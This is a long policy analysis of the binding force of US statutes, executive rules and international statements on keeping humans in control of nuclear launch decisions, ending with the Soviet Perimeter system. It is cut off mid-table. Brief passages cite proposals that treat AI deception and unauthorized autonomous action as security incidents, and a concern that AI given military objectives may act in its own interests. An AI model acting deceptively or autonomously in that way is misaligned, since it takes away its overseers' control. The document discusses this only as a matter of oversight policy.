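Congress seems to have enacted only the two weakest kinds of provision on AI in nuclear launch decisions, the "sense of Congress" and the statement of policy. A sense of Congress records an opinion, and nobody has to act on it. A statement of policy declares US policy. Officials ought to respect it when they write plans and buy equipment, but it usually creates no duty, deadline or penalty. Of the stronger kinds, a ban on spending forbids officials to use federal money for a given purpose, so it can stop a system before anyone builds it. An operational prohibition makes the act itself unlawful, no matter who paid for the equipment, and an officer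 ordered to do it would have a duty to refuse. A criminal prohibition adds punishment for violations.

The difference between a statement of policy and a prohibition has mattered more since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy under which companies selling AI to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A company that accepts "any lawful use" can't forbid a nuclear use that the law allows, and a statement of policy, unlike a prohibition, probably makes no use unlawful.

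The main American texts since 2023 are these:

| Text | Kind of rule | Part of a launch decision it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act (2023) | Ban on spending | Launch, and choice of targets, by an autonomous weapon | Expired without a vote |
| White House framework on AI in national security (October 2024) | Prohibition within the executive branch | Informing and executing | Almost certainly rescinded in June 2026 |
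| Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 | Sense of Congress and statement of policy | Executing | In force |
| Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 | Operational prohibition | The decision to launch or detonate | Not enacted |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (June 2026) | Approval by a senior official and notice to Congress | Choice of targets and launch, possibly more | Not enacted |

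### Section 1638

Congress passed section 1638 in December 2024 as part of its annual defense authorization act. ETO, a research group that tracks AI legislation, compiled a list of the act's AI provisions, and section 1638 is the only one on it about nuclear weapons. The full text, which ETO publishes in its AGORA database as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts.

The first is a sense of Congress, and it mostly encourages the use of AI. Congress said that AI could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient to reduce the risk of collateral damage, and improve the computer modelling that helps to maintain the weapons. It added that "particular care" is necessary to avoid making the country's most important strategic assets easier to compromise. Two of these uses, planning and early warning, are close to the information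 a President would act on. Better planning software could help write the strike options in the Black Book. The reference to early warning concerns the security of the networks, which might mean detecting intruders. It does not cover interpreting what the sensors pick up, but Congress did not discourage that use either.

In the second part, Congress states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how the weapons function, how the military confirms that a message is genuine, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the President's decisions on nuclear use.

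The word "positive" makes this principle fairly strict, because someone must act, for example by turning a key, before the launch can go ahead. A "human on the loop", who watches an automatic launch sequence and could stop it but doesn't, has taken no positive action and so would not satisfy the principle. The looser wording "control and involvement" in the joint Western text of 2022 might allow this arrangement.

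The principle applies only to "execution", though. It covers the steps that follow the President's decision, including validating messages, but not the decision itself. The launch in the earlier forty-tracks example would comply with section 1638, because the order was genuine and people carried it out.

"Nuclear safeguards" is hard to read as including safeguards against false warnings, such as the comparison of satellite and radar data, because none of the three ways that Congress listed concerns what the President knows. The drafters also had a broader model in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which had paired "informing" with "executing" two years earlier, but the statute has a counterpart only for "executing."

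The statute is weak even for execution. Congress wrote "should not" rather than "shall not", defined none of the terms, and required no report on compliance. An official who ignored the policy would probably risk nothing worse than angry questions from a congressional committee.

Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped develop the provision. It led a coalition that included former defense officials, arms control experts and AI safety researchers, and worked with the armed services committees of both chambers. Its allies in Congress were Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs. Encode's vice president, Sunny Gandhi, said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems".

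Encode also says that the measure keeps "final authorization" under human control. That reasonably describes what its supporters wanted, but the text only assumes that the President decides and does not require it. The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, also went beyond the text in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, which reads section 1638 as a direction to keep nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in the section.

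The same group saw that the provision left a lot out and wanted the next defense act to extend the policy to every strategic decision about escalation in a theater of war. This would have covered the conventional fighting that might lead to nuclear use. The group also wanted the Pentagon to consider a problem of misaligned AI that section 1638 does not address, which is whether giving AI systems military objectives makes them more likely to act in their own interests instead of following instructions.

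### The Block Nuclear Launch Act

Markey and Lieu had proposed a stronger bill the year before with Representatives Don Beyer, a Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Republican. It would have prohibited federal spending on any nuclear launch by an "autonomous weapons system" that was not under "meaningful human control", according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). It would also have barred such a system from selecting or engaging targets for a nuclear launch, according to a Verge article on the site techyes. The sponsors said the bill would carry out the recommendation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the Framingham Source reported.

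Read literally, the ban applies at launch, after the government has paid for the missile and the crew. In practice, it would have affected purchasing decisions years earlier, because officials would have had little reason to buy an automatic launch system that nobody could lawfully use. Officials who bought one anyway would have had to explain the purchase to auditors.

The bill covered the choice of targets, an earlier step in the launch decision than section 1638 reaches, but only for an "autonomous weapons system". A program that ranks targets for a human planner or classifies radar tracks is not obviously a weapons system. The bill's spending ban had no counterpart to the 2022 posture review's promise about "informing" the President, so the Verge article was only partly right to describe the bill as codifying the Pentagon's rule from that review.

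The House version had 25 cosponsors, five of them Republicans, and the Senate version had three, none of them Republican. ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) shows no Senate action after 1 May 2023, when the bill was introduced and sent to the Armed Services Committee. Both versions expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then, their sponsors had obtained the statement of policy in section 1638, which is weaker than a spending ban but became law.

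### The defense acts for 2026 and 2027

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) identify the ones they consider most important, which are about military AI in general. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for very advanced AI. The committee's report to Congress, due by 31 January 2027, must include a strategy with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons.

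Section 1533 could matter for nuclear warning because it requires the Pentagon to test its major AI systems against a common standard by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A program that helps a few dozen officers assess a missile warning could fall below that number. Basumallik and colleagues argue more generally that some of the most powerful systems, in some of the most consequential roles, may have few users, and they recommend that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess those systems.

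The bill for fiscal year 2027 could change the law much more. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang traces the idea to the 2023 bill. The new version would ban the use itself, so it would apply regardless of who paid for the system. It also has more support, since the committee's Republican majority accepted it as part of a longer text that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

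Liang calls this ban categorical, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The nuclear ban is absolute if that condition applies only to lethal force. If it applies to both, AI could take part in a launch decision as long as the human judgement was "appropriate", a standard the Pentagon has used for years but, as Liang notes, never clearly defined.

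It is also unclear whether the ban would cover AI used to inform the decision. The senators probably meant only that AI must not make the decision itself. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, and if the senators had wanted to ban every AI-assisted warning or briefing, they would probably have said so explicitly. But a President who reads an AI-generated assessment and then orders a strike has, in a sense, used AI for the decision. If the ban covered that indirect use, it would go further than any American commitment so far.

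The House committee's version is less specific. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy, with requirements to preserve "existing human command responsibility for the use of force", as Basumallik and colleagues report. The two chambers would have to agree on one text, which might not include the nuclear ban.

The bill had not become law by early December. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on taking it up, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In late October the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, was still urging Congress to add guardrails on military AI to the bill. The defense spending bill, where Congress could ban funds, was a Senate committee draft in mid-November.

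### Two bills that would reach further

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. Liang describes it as containing a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which the Senate committee left out of its draft. Section 3 of the bill, at least, would allow this use with approval. It classes AI that selects nuclear targets or carries out a launch as a "high-consequence" application. The military could use such a system in real operations only with written approval from an official at or above the level of an under secretary of defense, or from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

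The approval would depend on realistic testing, including tests against an adversary where feasible. The Pentagon would also have to document how the system can fail, train its operators, give them clear procedures for overriding it, and keep records for later investigation. It would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before the first use. These conditions address the indirect path more closely than a ban on machine decisions does, because they concern whether people can recognise and reject a bad output.

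It is less clear whether they would apply to nuclear warning. The bill's definition of a high-consequence application mentions "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", but the list of applications that the defense secretary must put in this class mentions only nuclear targeting and launch. A secretary could therefore cite the list to keep warning software out of the process, or the definition to include it.

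Gillibrand's bill also treats some behavior by AI models as a security incident, including deception and "unauthorized autonomous action" that the Pentagon did not already know about. This comes close to naming misaligned AI, which the other texts leave out.

A second bill, Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, covers weapons systems that use AI to recommend targets or "courses of action". These systems would have to show operators the quality of the underlying data in or near real time. This would help an officer judge a missile warning, but Schiff did not write the rule for nuclear command. It fits badly there because it gives the final judgement to a "designated commander", defined as a commissioned officer, while the President, who makes the final judgement in a nuclear launch, is a civilian. Both bills went to the Armed Services Committee in June, and neither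 had become law by early December.

### The executive rule of October 2024

For about a year and a half, the executive branch held itself to a stricter rule than any Congress had enacted. In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* notes that the White House published a framework with it that prohibited certain uses of AI. One prohibited use was removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions on nuclear use. This is the White House rule that DiNapoli quotes.

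It turned the promise of the 2022 posture review into an instruction to agencies about what they must not do with AI. It also covered "informing", which section 1638 does not. An official who wanted to replace the warning teams with software would have had to explain why the teams' judgement was not critical, or ask the White House to change the rule. However, any President could cancel it with a signature.

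President Trump did so on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". Trump did not mention the framework by name, but it came out with Biden's memorandum, and "associated guidance" is hard to read as meaning anything else. The prohibition therefore almost certainly no longer applies.

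This does not mean that Trump wanted to automate nuclear decisions. A month earlier, his administration had repeated the promise of a human in the loop to the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The new memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and its published text does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires respect for the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals", presumably excluding AI. It also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by early September. Either could contain the old prohibition, but other governments would have no way of knowing if it appeared only in the annex.

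The memorandum's published text gives less protection than the framework did. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop. A program that summarises intelligence may meet this standard even if someone can correct its summary only after the President has read it. The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which the military depends. There is good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off a warning system in a crisis, but the directive also removes one of the few outside checks on how the military uses the models.

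According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, the administration decided not to follow the 2022 posture review with a full review involving all the relevant agencies, and the Pentagon is reviewing nuclear strategy internally.

### How far Congress can bind the President

Any stronger statute would raise a constitutional question. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and pay for the armed forces, and to make rules for them. No court has decided how these powers apply to the command of nuclear weapons. Lawyers usually start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 steel seizure case. Jackson reasoned that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress, because he can then rely only on powers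 that Congress cannot take away. The dispute is about which parts of nuclear command Congress cannot take away.

Congress's power is most disputed when it tries to limit the President's choice to strike. Markey's *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), a proposed amendment to the defense bill for 2026, is based on Congress's power to declare war, on the reasoning that starting a nuclear war is as serious a decision. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters, a Democratic congressman, proposes a milder limit, under which the defense secretary would have to certify that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. He concedes that critics have a point when they say such a law would constrain the President in a crisis.

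The argument from Congress's power to declare war is much weaker once an attack has begun, because few people doubt that a President may respond without waiting for Congress. Peters's bill understandably exempts launch on warning, since there would be no time for the certificate, but this removes the check in the case where a false warning is most dangerous.

A ban on letting AI decide is easier to defend. It leaves the President free to decide whether to launch and prevents only handing that decision to a machine. A President who feared that a first strike would kill the whole leadership might still want that option, and could argue that arranging for automatic retaliation is itself an exercise of command. Congress could answer that it has always decided which weapons the military may have, and that an automatic launch system is another weapon. Congress's argument seems stronger, though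 a court might never consider it.

Congress has its clearest authority over equipment and procedures. It banned Huawei's telecommunications equipment from government use in the defense act for 2019 and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek in the act for 2026, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's draft for 2027, includes a section prohibiting reductions in the number of intercontinental missiles. If Congress can decide how many missiles there are, it can very probably require that warning officers see the satellite and radar data separately before software combines them, or that someone independent test the software first. Its authority would be in doubt only if it also forbade the President to act until the officers had finished checking.

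The Constitution leaves Congress the most room to act on the indirect path, where it has legislated least. Enforcement would be difficult on either path. No judge could step in during the half hour of a missile's flight, and secrecy would keep most violations out of court at other times. A statute would work mainly through the Pentagon's lawyers and procurement officials, who would have to apply it long before any crisis, and through the congressional committees with access to classified information about what the Pentagon has bought.

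## How far the promise has spread among other states

Russia, India and Pakistan have accepted human control over nuclear weapons in some form, as have the United States, Britain, France and China. The Arms Control Association, which tracks countries' statements on the subject, listed none from Israel or North Korea in July 2026.

Yet when the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution demanding human control, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

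| State | What its own statements put under human control | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Informing and executing the President's decisions on nuclear use | Against |
| United Kingdom | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use; political control of the weapons | Against |
| France | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Against |
| Russia | The "field of nuclear weapons", where humans play a "decisive" part | Against |
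| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Decisions on nuclear use, as a principle it supports | Abstained |
| Israel | No known statement | Against |
| North Korea | No known statement | Against |

### Russia

Russia's clearest statement is in its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia wrote that human involvement and judgment have a "decisive role" in "the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The quoted English comes from an unofficial machine translation, so individual words may be unreliable.

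Still, the general sense is fairly clear. The "field of nuclear weapons" could cover warning, planning and the movement of weapons, while the Western text of 2022 covers only decisions on use. "Judgment" also requires more of a person than "involvement" does. But a human role can be decisive even if machines do nearly everything else. In the earlier example of the forty tracks, the president's choice would have been decisive although nobody had judged whether the tracks were real. Russia describes this as its existing practice and presumably sees no conflict with Perimetr, its last-resort launch system.

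Russia was more guarded in the comments on military AI in general that it sent to the UN in response to a General Assembly resolution of December 2024. It called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for a decision to use force. But it opposed putting the terms "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "predictability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

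This objection has some merit, since Britain, France and the United States have not defined "control and involvement" either. Russia also listed several ways of exercising human control, so it doesn't reject the idea. But its own report uses "involvement" and "judgment" just as vaguely. Russia seems to be resisting a standard that other governments could use to judge its practice.

### India and Pakistan

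On 3 November 2025, India's delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans". This wording comes from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). In February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

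Misri's wording covers more kinds of decision, such as raising the alert level or moving missiles out of their bases, which are decisions regarding nuclear weapons but not decisions to use them. But "under human control" is a little looser than "taken by humans", because a person who can reverse a machine's decision could be said to control it. Neither statement covers the information on which a leader decides. India probably left that out on purpose, because its delegate also told the committee that AI could improve nuclear command systems.

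Pakistan has endorsed the principle but has not quite made a promise of its own. In its submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had publicly committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". Pakistan accepts the phrase that Russia wants to keep out of agreements, but it does not say what its own command authority will do.

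Pakistan's submission is more useful on the indirect path. Pakistan warned that commanders might trust an AI's recommendations too much, and that a faulty or manipulated early warning system could start a conflict. It also argued that AI-assisted surveillance could give a state false confidence that a first strike would destroy its opponent's nuclear forces. No promise to keep a human in the loop addresses this last danger, because a leader could take plenty of time, consult every adviser and still order a strike based on an AI's mistaken estimate.

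Pakistan wants the Conference on Disarmament to set up a body to negotiate measures. These could include a commitment not to replace human judgement in decisions on nuclear use, a ban on using AI to manipulate data or to target another state's nuclear command systems, and restraints on AI capabilities that could be used to start pre-emptive strikes. Pakistan had already proposed a new agenda item on military AI there in 2023.

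The conference decides by consensus, which Pakistan sees as an advantage because it protects every state's vital interests. The consensus rule also lets any member stop the talks. In October 2025 France, also speaking for Britain and the United States, complained in its *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025) that two states had for decades blocked negotiations there on a different treaty, one to ban the production of material for nuclear weapons.

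### Israel and North Korea

Israel and North Korea voted against the 2025 resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists neither among the states that explained their votes on it. In the same debate, Israel criticized two Arab-sponsored drafts on the Middle East, and North Korea rejected paragraphs in other drafts that called for it to give up its weapons.

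Israel and North Korea probably have different reasons for saying nothing about human control. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about how it would decide to use them would come close to confirming it. North Korea is open about having them, and its delegate told the committee that its status as a nuclear-weapon state was irreversible. It may see no benefit in making promises to governments that refuse to recognise that status.

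Israel and North Korea have not promised to keep humans in control of the decision to launch, so neither would be breaking a commitment if it handed part of that decision to a machine. Their votes are not evidence that either has done so, because Britain, France and the United States voted the same way while repeating their own promise.

### The Seoul blueprint

Other governments have had two chances to adopt the Western wording of 2022 as a general rule. The United States included it in the first version of its political declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it that November. The wording reappeared in the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in Seoul. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the blueprint, according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024).

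The blueprint calls it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. GZERO Media described this as a promise to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control. That overstates the wording, because a government that agrees human control is crucial has not promised to maintain it.

Most of the countries that adopted the blueprint have no nuclear weapons, so for them the sentence expresses what they expect of others. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan are the only endorsers that have them. Pakistan is therefore the only nuclear-armed state outside the original three to have accepted, at least as a principle, that humans should control how a decision is informed as well as the decision itself. China has accepted only that humans should control the decision itself, in the statement by Biden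 and Xi two months after Seoul.

Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration from the summit's third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, used the meeting to explain China's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Whatever the declaration contains on nuclear weapons lacks the support of the United States, which had helped to write the original sentence and endorsed it in Seoul.

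### What the General Assembly demanded

In 2025 Mexico submitted a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. It was the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject, as Klare notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). Mexico had consulted other governments since July and softened the text to win support. It assured them that the draft would create no new body or process and cost nothing. The First Committee approved it on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

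On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands", in the first paragraph after its preamble, that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until the total elimination of nuclear weapons. But the resolution is not legally binding.

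The demand is broader than the 2022 promise because it applies to whole systems, whereas the promise covers only "critical" actions. But the demand is also looser, because people can control a system without judging its output. The officers who passed on the forty tracks presumably had control and oversight in the sense that they could have monitored the software and switched it off, but they had no time to find out whether it was right. The demand also covers only the command system, so it might not apply to an intelligence program that gradually shapes a leader's view of the enemy.

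In the more practical second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control. The states' own promises contain little or nothing about how to put human control into operation. A government that took the request seriously might have to explain who checks the radar data before a warning reaches the leader, and what that person can do if the software seems to be wrong. The Assembly also asks governments to report on these measures, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can easily justify publishing nothing.

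The Assembly also asked that the published policies state that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This most naturally means that an AI must not order a launch. The phrase could also mean that an AI must not start the process, for example by recommending a strike that nobody had asked it to consider. The request would then restrict AI advice as well as decisions.

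The preamble describes the indirect path more plainly than any national commitment does. The Assembly is concerned about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", about less time to respond, and about hallucinations and misleading outputs that could lead to accidental nuclear use. However, a preamble only explains why the Assembly is acting, and this part had less support than the rest. The Assembly approved the paragraph on technical flaws in a separate vote of 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions.

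Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on that paragraph. Its delegate thought the paragraph confused general digital risks with those specific to AI, and might exaggerate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. The first criticism is reasonable, since an intruder can get into any computer. The second seems less fair, because the paragraph describes flawed outputs that could "in turn" have catastrophic results, which can happen indirectly, through people who believe the outputs.

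### Why the three Western states voted against it

The resolution was close to what Britain, France and the United States had already promised. Its preamble quotes the promise but attributes it only to France and Britain. On 31 October, France explained the vote on behalf of all three states. It said that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and in the next sentence it repeated their 2022 commitment in nearly the original words.

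The three states that voted against the text had a point about its treatment of AI's benefits. The Assembly mentions that AI could help with disarmament, for example by making it easier to verify, but does not mention better warning or fewer false alarms, which the American advisory commission had hoped for in 2021. Australia and Switzerland made much the same complaint but voted in favour. Australia's delegate said the draft sent "an important demand signal" about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Japan also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. The complaint alone therefore doesn't explain the three votes against.

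The three states' statement makes it less likely that their rejection of the treaty banning nuclear weapons explains their position on this draft. They objected to four other drafts for referring to that treaty, but did not make that objection here.

Concern about global governance of AI may have been an additional reason for the American vote. The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare quotes the American delegation's warning that the broader text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. But Britain and France did not oppose that resolution, so this concern can't explain their votes on the nuclear one.

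A more likely explanation is that the three governments did not want other states to decide what their promise requires. Their own text lets each government judge which actions are critical. The Assembly dropped the word "critical" and asked for published policies. Mennesson and Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggest that the nuclear-weapon states that opposed the resolution wanted to avoid this kind of expectation, which even a non-binding text can create. The three governments did not give this reason themselves.

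### Why Russia opposed it and the Asian powers abstained

Russia gave broader reasons. Its delegate said that the risks of AI in nuclear command should not be separated from other questions of strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. He called the draft premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, which would leave any commitment open to different interpretations.

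That last point is correct, and it applies to every commitment so far, including Russia's own. It could equally be a reason to start working on definitions, which the resolution encourages by calling for "common understandings". The forum that Russia prefers had not produced much either. The five nuclear-weapon states had failed to agree to keep a human in the loop after the United States proposed it to them in 2023.

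India abstained for reasons that partly overlap with Russia's. It said that states needed to discuss AI in nuclear command further because they lacked a common understanding of the concepts. It also thought AI could improve nuclear command, and did not want the Assembly to stigmatise a whole technology.

According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the text left out risks outside command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose. The first objection fits Pakistan's own submission, which had warned about AI in conventional war and surveillance. Pakistan supported the principle, but the second objection suggests that it did not want to publish how it applies the principle.

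China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS. China's remarks about a different draft, by Japan, suggest that it may have objected partly to the request for published policies. In those remarks, it argued that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and should not follow a uniform standard, because countries differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their security. Voting against the resolution might have been awkward, though, because its preamble takes note of China's statement with the United States and urges other states to make similar ones. China was also publicly supporting the general principle at the time, and said in a November 2025 white paper on arms control that it was essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions".

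Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

### The 2026 review conference

Supporters of stronger language tried again at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York in spring 2026. The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the final document on 6 May. The draft called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026).

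This language resembles the British promise of June 2022, with the word "effective" added. Many states supported it. Several also wanted the document to require effective human control specifically over decisions on nuclear use, which would have put roughly what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima into a treaty-wide document. Several thought the document did too little about AI in nuclear command systems.

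The Association's report mentions no objection to human control from any nuclear-weapon state. But it dates from 11 May, before the president was due to revise the draft, so it does not show whether the sentence survived later negotiations or who might have opposed it. The report does describe open disputes on other subjects. The United States called several elements of the paragraphs on nuclear testing "problematic", Iran objected to being singled out over its nuclear program, and European states wanted the document to name Russia as responsible for the danger to Ukraine's nuclear plants.

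The conference ended later that month without a final document because of disputes over Iran's nuclear program and the war. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the five nuclear-weapon states would have accepted a sentence on human control. But it left the treaty's members without agreed language on the subject for the second review conference in a row.

### The next UN session and the ban treaty

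Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the General Assembly's agenda again for its 2026 session. Delegations had already said what they wanted from a follow-up. Switzerland thought the 2025 text did not explain concretely enough how the work should continue, or what is special about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Australia encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon states. The United States asked for votes on the annual nuclear resolutions only every second or third year. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

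The latest appeal came from the 75 countries committed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since January 2021 and bans the weapons for its members. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that AI was already a concern at a meeting before the treaty's first review conference, held in New York at the start of December 2026. On 4 December, the countries called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

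All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said it had influenced them anyway. Her examples were a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a broader French law on compensation for test victims. Both concern harm from past tests, and a government can acknowledge that harm without revealing how it would decide to launch.

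## Automatic launch, the path the commitments close

Every government that has promised human control over nuclear weapons appears to rule out letting a machine decide by itself to use them. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter (Perimetr in Russian), often called Dead Hand, which was meant to retaliate if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. Perimeter is a useful test of the promises because people have a role in it, though accounts differ on how large that role is.

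### How Perimeter works

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explained the launches, using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details.

The exercise began when the General Staff, the highest military body, sent part of the unlock codes to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The General Staff normally keeps these codes to itself so that lower ranks cannot launch without permission. From then on the station could order a launch on its own. In a real war it would do so if it lost contact with the General Staff and its sensors detected nuclear explosions nearby. It would send the order and the codes to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These would fly over the missile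 fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, which would fire without any action by their crews. In the exercise, one such rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

The people at the station matter most. Blair mentions only a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives them a larger role. It describes a system that checks for radiation, seismic shocks and changes in air pressure, tests its link to the leadership and, if the link is down, transfers launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts three duty officers there.

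The officers may not feel free to refuse, even if they are. Thompson (2009) points out that they would be soldiers trained to follow checklists, surrounded by evidence that the enemy had just destroyed their country. He asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, what he would do alone in the bunker. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a version without those officers ever entered service. In an interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, missile designer Viktor Surikov said his team had designed a trigger to launch the command rockets automatically. The head of his institute and the Communist Party official responsible for military industry approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, apparently chief of the General Staff by then, rejected it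 on another general's advice, and according to Surikov it "was never realized". A second general told the same researchers that the Soviets had found such systems too dangerous and unreliable. But several other officials said the trigger was deployed, to be activated only in a crisis (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

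Surikov had little reason to deny that his own design had succeeded, though he might not have known about a later decision. Some of the disagreement may also be about words. If an officer launches by carrying out a mechanical procedure, one person could say the officer decided and another could call the launch automatic.

Perimeter probably still exists. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has described it as improved and functioning, and in 2020 Putin urged officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced" they were, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. How much of the launch decision the current version leaves to people is not public.

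### Whether it would satisfy the promises

Russia is bound only by its own statement, but the other texts can be tried on Perimeter too.

| Wording | If officers in the bunker decide | If the trigger is automatic |
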